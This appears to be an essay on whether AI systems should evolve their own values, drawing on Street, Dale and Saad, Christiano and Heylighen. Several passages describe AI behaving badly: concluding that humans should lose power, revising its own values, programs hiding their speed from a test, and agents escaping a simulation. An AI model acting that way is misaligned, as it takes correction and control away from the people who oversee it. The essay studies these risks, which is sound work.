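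A creature that learned about the designer might have reason to be angry about how the designer had treated it, particularly if the designer had wanted a meek population to exploit. But it could still ask whether it had any reason to be gentle, and keep the trait or try to change it, just as a creature in the accidental world could.

This suggests that ownership depends more on what an agent can do with a value than on where the value came from. The daughter's claim to her honesty is strong because she examined what her parents had taught her and dropped some of it. It also helped that her parents did not control her friends, her teachers or the books she read, and that she could leave home. A designer may control everything a simulated agent ever meets, including whether it can discover any other way to live.

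An agent that could question its values, learn about alternatives and revise what it wanted would have a claim to its values much like a person's. Evolution might produce such an agent, but a programmer might also build in the ability deliberately. The agents whose evolved values researchers have studied most closely cannot do this. The Ents, for example, cannot consider whether coins are worth wanting.

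## Whether independent values would be better or truer

An agent can own a bad value. A gang leader who has thought hard about cruelty and decided in favour of it owns that value as fully as the daughter owns her honesty. So even if Gudmunsen's project succeeded in producing agents whose values owed little to any designer, it would still be unclear whether those values were good and whether people would be safe around the agents.

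Whether an agent's values are independent, good or safe for people are separate questions. An evolved agent that wants only to stack pebbles on a distant moon has values that may be independent, worthless and harmless. An agent that cares equally about every creature able to suffer might have excellent values and conclude that people should lose their power because they keep billions of animals in farms. *Safe AI and moral AI* treats safety and moral alignment as separate targets for similar reasons, and argues that avoiding large-scale harm should come first where the two conflict.

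### The case for a non-human viewpoint

Gudmunsen argues that artificial agents with independent values could help people become more objective. One person's beliefs reflect that person's nature and experience. Science and public debate correct for this by setting many people's views against each other, but everyone who takes part is human, so errors that come from human nature remain. Consulting still more people, Gudmunsen writes, is "like trying to dry yourself with a wet towel". Gudmunsen thinks visitors from another planet would help most, and that artificial agents are the next best thing. Gudmunsen also reviews evidence that groups can reason better when their members think differently, but grants that people might not make good use of an artificial member.

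Disagreement with an agent whose values developed independently would be informative, but it would not show who was right. Suppose agents evolve in a world where nobody meets the same enemy twice, and they see no point in revenge. Their indifference would suggest that the human taste for revenge depends on repeated encounters, which some social species never have. People might then re-examine their reasons for wanting revenge, but they would not have learned that it is wrong.

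The agents don't need good values or any power to serve this purpose. A philosopher could learn from a species with monstrous values in a sealed simulation. Gudmunsen's argument therefore supports creating and studying independent values, but not letting agents act on them.

Some people instead want AI to have independent values out of fairness to the AI. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and building dangerous ones. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, mention that such systems may be owed some say in what they value, which is one source of this conflict. If so, an AI could have a right to its own values even if those values were no better than its maker's and less safe for people.

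### Norms that emerge between minds

Other researchers hope that some independence will make AI safer. Emergent Machine Ethics, or EME, is a research framework that developed in communities such as SIG-AGI in Japan. Its supporters want humans and AI systems to work out norms for living together by interacting, rather than have people write them all in advance.

They give three reasons for not relying on human control. They expect people to be unable to understand what superintelligent systems do, and training with human feedback works only while people can. Human values also change, so a fixed set goes out of date. And when many AI systems interact, they can behave as a group in ways that are very hard to control.

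The framework has three branches. In the first, researchers use game theory and simulations of many learning agents to find out when cooperative norms arise and last. In the second, they would build a system in which people and AI systems judge each other's conduct, and in which an AI could refuse to let anyone use its abilities to make weapons. In the third, people use familiar training methods to give early AI systems human values as a starting point. Later, people and AI systems are supposed to influence each other's values.

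The three reasons show that control is difficult, but not that emergence would go better. If people can't follow what a superintelligent system is doing, they will also struggle to tell whether its norms protect them. EME's supporters say they hope friendly norms will emerge, and acknowledge that they may not.

The resulting norms would not be independent of people either. The third branch starts with human values, and the supporters suggest limiting computing power and communication to make cooperation more likely. Both are value choices. The supporters also chose living together as the aim before any norm had emerged.

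Much of the first branch concerns evolutionarily stable strategies. A strategy is stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a rare alternative cannot spread. Suppose AI systems can each use 1 unit of computing power to help people, who provide repairs worth 3 units only to the systems that help them. Helpers gain 2 units and refusers gain nothing, so helping is stable. If robots later take over most of the repairs and people can offer only 0.5 units, helpers lose 0.5 and refusers spread. Helping is then no longer stable, though it is just as good for people as before.

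EME's first international workshop took place in Singapore on 27 January 2026, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to the *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics*, the organisers received 23 papers and accepted 11. They brought EME researchers together with formal methods researchers, who specify ethical rules precisely and verify that a system follows them. The report presents the two approaches as complementary. The workshop suggests growing interest in EME, but it isn't evidence that AI systems left to interact will treat people well.

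The report also calls the first branch "value-neutral". One line of research compares living things with AI systems, which face some of the same problems, such as preserving themselves with limited resources, but under different constraints. For example, animals die, while AI systems might not. On this account, living things develop ways of protecting the individual, while AI systems develop ways of optimising the collective. A neutral science could establish that this is true, but not whether a norm of sacrificing individuals to the collective is good, which would matter a great deal to the people living under it.

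### When agreement is evidence

Suppose many separately evolved populations all came to believe that the strong should not torment the weak. Their agreement would support the conclusion that they had discovered a moral truth, much as matching measurements from several laboratories support a scientific result, but only if the runs were independent of each other and selection made a population more likely to reach the norm if the norm were true.

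Suppose a run reaches the norm with a probability of 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each independent run that reaches it then multiplies the odds in its favour by 4, and n such runs multiply them by

(0.8 / 0.2)ⁿ = 4ⁿ

Three independent runs multiply the odds that the norm is true by 64. If all three share a hidden cause that determines the result, such as the same first organism, the second and third add no evidence. If moral truth has no effect on selection, a run is equally likely to reach the norm whether or not the norm is true, so the odds never change. The table shows the probability that the norm is true, starting from 50 percent.

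| Conditions | After one run | After three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection tracks truth, runs are independent | 80 percent | 98 percent |
| Selection tracks truth, runs share a hidden cause | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Selection does not track truth | 50 percent | 50 percent |

Independence is hard to secure, because an assumption that every team shares can produce agreement across all their worlds. Ensuring that the populations' values track the truth is even harder, because selection can lead every population to the same mistake, even about something as important as predators. According to a common explanation that Heylighen recounts, people sense someone behind natural events because overlooking an enemy can be fatal, so it is generally safer to assume that one is there.

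In a simple hypothetical case, predators cause 5 percent of the rustles in the grass. An animal loses 1 unit of energy by running away and 100 by staying when there is a predator. An animal that always runs loses 1 unit per rustle, while one that never runs loses 5 on average. If animals can't tell the rustles apart, a thousand separate populations could evolve to treat every rustle as a predator, and they would be wrong 95 percent of the time.

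The same caution applies to cooperation. If cooperation was advantageous in almost every world, that alone would explain why it kept evolving, whether or not it was good. As a value, it would be counterfactually independent of the designer, but we still wouldn't know whether it was true.

### Street's dilemma

The question of whether selection tracks moral truth also arises for humans. Realists believe that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes towards them, and Street (2006) puts the question to them in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Her premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. For example, people in very different cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite views would have left few descendants. If people had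 evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, human morality would presumably be very different, even after much reflection.

A realist has to say how this influence relates to the independent truth. One option is to say that the two are unrelated. Street argues that relying on evolved values would then be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which could get there only by luck. Careful thought would not correct the values, because people can test a value only against their other values, and selection has influenced those too.

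The other option is that ancestors who recognised moral truths had more descendants. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one, in which the judgement that one should return a favour works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Both connect a situation with a response that helped people's ancestors reproduce. This explanation works equally well whether the judgement is true or false. Street concludes that realism is mistaken and that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who do the valuing.

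The second option looks even harder to defend for simulated agents, because researchers can read the rules of their world. In Bejjani and colleagues' simulated ocean, agents fought less when attacks did less damage, and the explanation involves only injury, food and reproduction. If such agents also evolved to value peace, anyone who thought the agents had discovered that peace is good would have to show how its goodness affected which of them reproduced.

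### How a realist can answer

Some realists meet this demand by identifying moral truths with facts that selection can respond to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes David Copp's theory, in which moral truths depend on which moral codes would let a society meet its basic needs, including stable cooperation and peace with its neighbours. Selection in a social species might track those truths fairly well. A simulated society could have such needs too, so its norms might be true in Copp's sense. But those norms might not require peace with humans if the society didn't count them as neighbours.

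Street replies that Copp's theory appeals to us because our minds evolved to care about such things, so it cannot provide an independent check. The wider dispute is unsettled. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to tracking theories are flawed, while *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* criticizes the two most popular replies to Street, including the kind that Copp gives. Skarsaune (2011) argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that one horn of Street's dilemma is tenable if a certain normative claim is true and the other if it is false, so the dilemma raises no new problem for realists.

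The realist's best reply seems to be that selection shaped our moral beliefs less than Street assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people have used mental abilities that evolved among hunter-gatherers to discover quantum field theory. They may have made similar discoveries in ethics. Someone who thinks human trafficking is wrong can explain that it causes terrible suffering and violates its victims' dignity. If these facts make it wrong, the belief is a response to moral reality and not just a product of selection. Street claims that selection has also contaminated the tools we use to reflect on our values, but this assumes the pervasive influence that she needs to prove.

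A sceptic could answer that physicists have experiments to correct them and moral philosophers have nothing as decisive. But even if the reply survives this objection, it gives a reason to trust reasoning, not selection. An evolved agent's values would deserve trust to the extent that the agent had reasoned well about them, and either evolution or an engineer might supply the ability to reason. Agreement among agents that had started with different values and thought them through would therefore be much better evidence for the shared values than agreement among populations that had never reflected.

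If Street is right instead, a different course of evolution would make different things valuable. Agents that evolved like lions would not be mistaken about cubs, and their values could not show that ours were mistaken. Gudmunsen's non-human viewpoint could still expose factual errors and inconsistencies in human thinking, but it would not bring people closer to a moral truth that holds for everyone.

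### When an AI doubts its own values

Dale and Saad apply arguments like Street's to AI, using an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. Some of these arguments concern all of morality, while others concern a single group of values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for humans over other animals.

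If these arguments succeed, an AI that copies human values will copy their faults. Letting AI evolve its own values may not avoid the problem, because selection shapes those values too, under conditions the designer partly chose. An argument that undermines human values because of where they came from would also undermine evolved ones, unless the agents' selection had tracked the truth better than ours did.

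Debunking arguments also create a safety problem. A capable AI will probably come across them and may apply them to its own values. It will know that people helped choose those values, and that people are products of evolution who often influence others for reasons unrelated to truth. Hiding the arguments might backfire, because the AI could take the secrecy as a sign that the arguments would justify changing its values.

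Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while responding correctly will not make a dangerous AI safe. For instance, an AI that learned to reject prejudice against other species might go on to reject people's special concern for friends and family. They also want people to be able to correct an AI's mistakes.

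One proposal would give power to a parliament of AI systems that think in different ways, and let it act only when most or all of them agree. Gudmunsen hopes that diverse minds will bring people closer to the truth, whereas this proposal uses diversity to keep the parliament from acting on mistakes. Suppose the parliament has five members, each with a 10 percent chance of falling for a bad argument. If their errors are independent and the rule is unanimity, the chance that all five fall for it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all learned the same weakness from the same data, so that they fail together, the chance is still one in ten.

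### Handing over the future

People may be unable to guarantee that an AI they build will do what they want. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* discusses whether it could then be acceptable to give control to an AI with other values, a question that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2018.

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if handing it the world would be better than a gamble with a 10 percent chance of human extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction has a value of 0 and an aligned AI a value of 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

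Christiano warns against confusing two reasons for caring about an AI. An AI that can suffer deserves decent treatment but might still do terrible things with the universe. People who are happy to leave the future to AI tend to think of it as humanity's child. Christiano finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* questions the opposite stereotype, that without extraordinary alignment efforts an AI would have alien or random preferences, such as wanting only paperclips.

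Christiano uses evolution in a thought experiment that he admits is wildly impractical. People simulate the Earth, restarting it until intelligent life evolves. When the simulated civilisation is slightly less advanced than ours, they show it the real world and hand over control. If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own world and receive another, and none would have to accept the 10 percent risk of extinction.

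A selfish civilisation could spoil the exchange by accepting a new world without giving up its old one. The simulators would therefore test each civilisation and release only those that would make the same offer to others. If one in ten passed, the simulators would need to simulate ten on average to find a successor.

Evolution plays almost the opposite role here to the one it plays for Gudmunsen. Christiano trusts the simulated civilisation more if it arose in the same way as ours, so his argument depends on the civilisation being like us rather than different. It also doesn't need the civilisation's values to be independent of the designer, since the test selects for generosity. A civilisation that suspected it was in a simulation might also pretend to be generous, just as Ofria's programs evolved to hide their speed from a test.

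A good outcome under this plan could still be unsafe for humans. Christiano is mainly concerned with what a successor would do with the rest of the universe, not with what would happen to people on Earth, so a civilisation that filled the galaxy with happy lives but left no room for humans might count as a good successor.

Christiano regards all this as a fallback. He thinks an aligned AI would be better because people could keep thinking before they made an irreversible choice. He guessed successors with other values might recover a quarter of the value lost by failing to align AI, but thought further reflection could lower this figure to zero or raise it above 90 percent.

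### Values that evolved through competition

Heylighen gives a reason to think evolved values would be especially dangerous. Like Hendrycks, Heylighen expects natural selection to produce selfishness. Heylighen argues that competition for scarce resources leads to pecking orders among animals and to wars and coups among people. In Heylighen's view, language models have no drive to dominate because people select them for usefulness. If Heylighen is right, a designer who made AI more independent by having it evolve to survive could give it the drives people fear.

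The simulations of altruism partly support this warning, because the agents that evolved to help mostly helped relatives or others like themselves, and humans would not belong to either group.

Heylighen's reassurance about language models is less convincing. It rests partly on rejecting the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Heylighen objects that an agent needs values to tell what is relevant. For example, a chess player with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, far too many to examine. Heylighen argues that living things avoid this problem because their intelligence and values evolved together, and that language models avoid it because they learned both from human writing.

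Chess programs beat the best human players by concentrating on promising moves, and they have no goal beyond winning. An agent needs to know what matters for its own goals, which may have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. An evolved agent could therefore understand its world extremely well and still have values that most people would find appalling.

Heylighen thinks simulating the evolution of self-maintaining systems could help researchers learn how goals and drives arise. Researchers could do this without giving the systems any power outside the simulation. If a drive to dominate evolved, they could study what produced it. The drive would threaten people only if the systems escaped the simulation or someone used them outside it.
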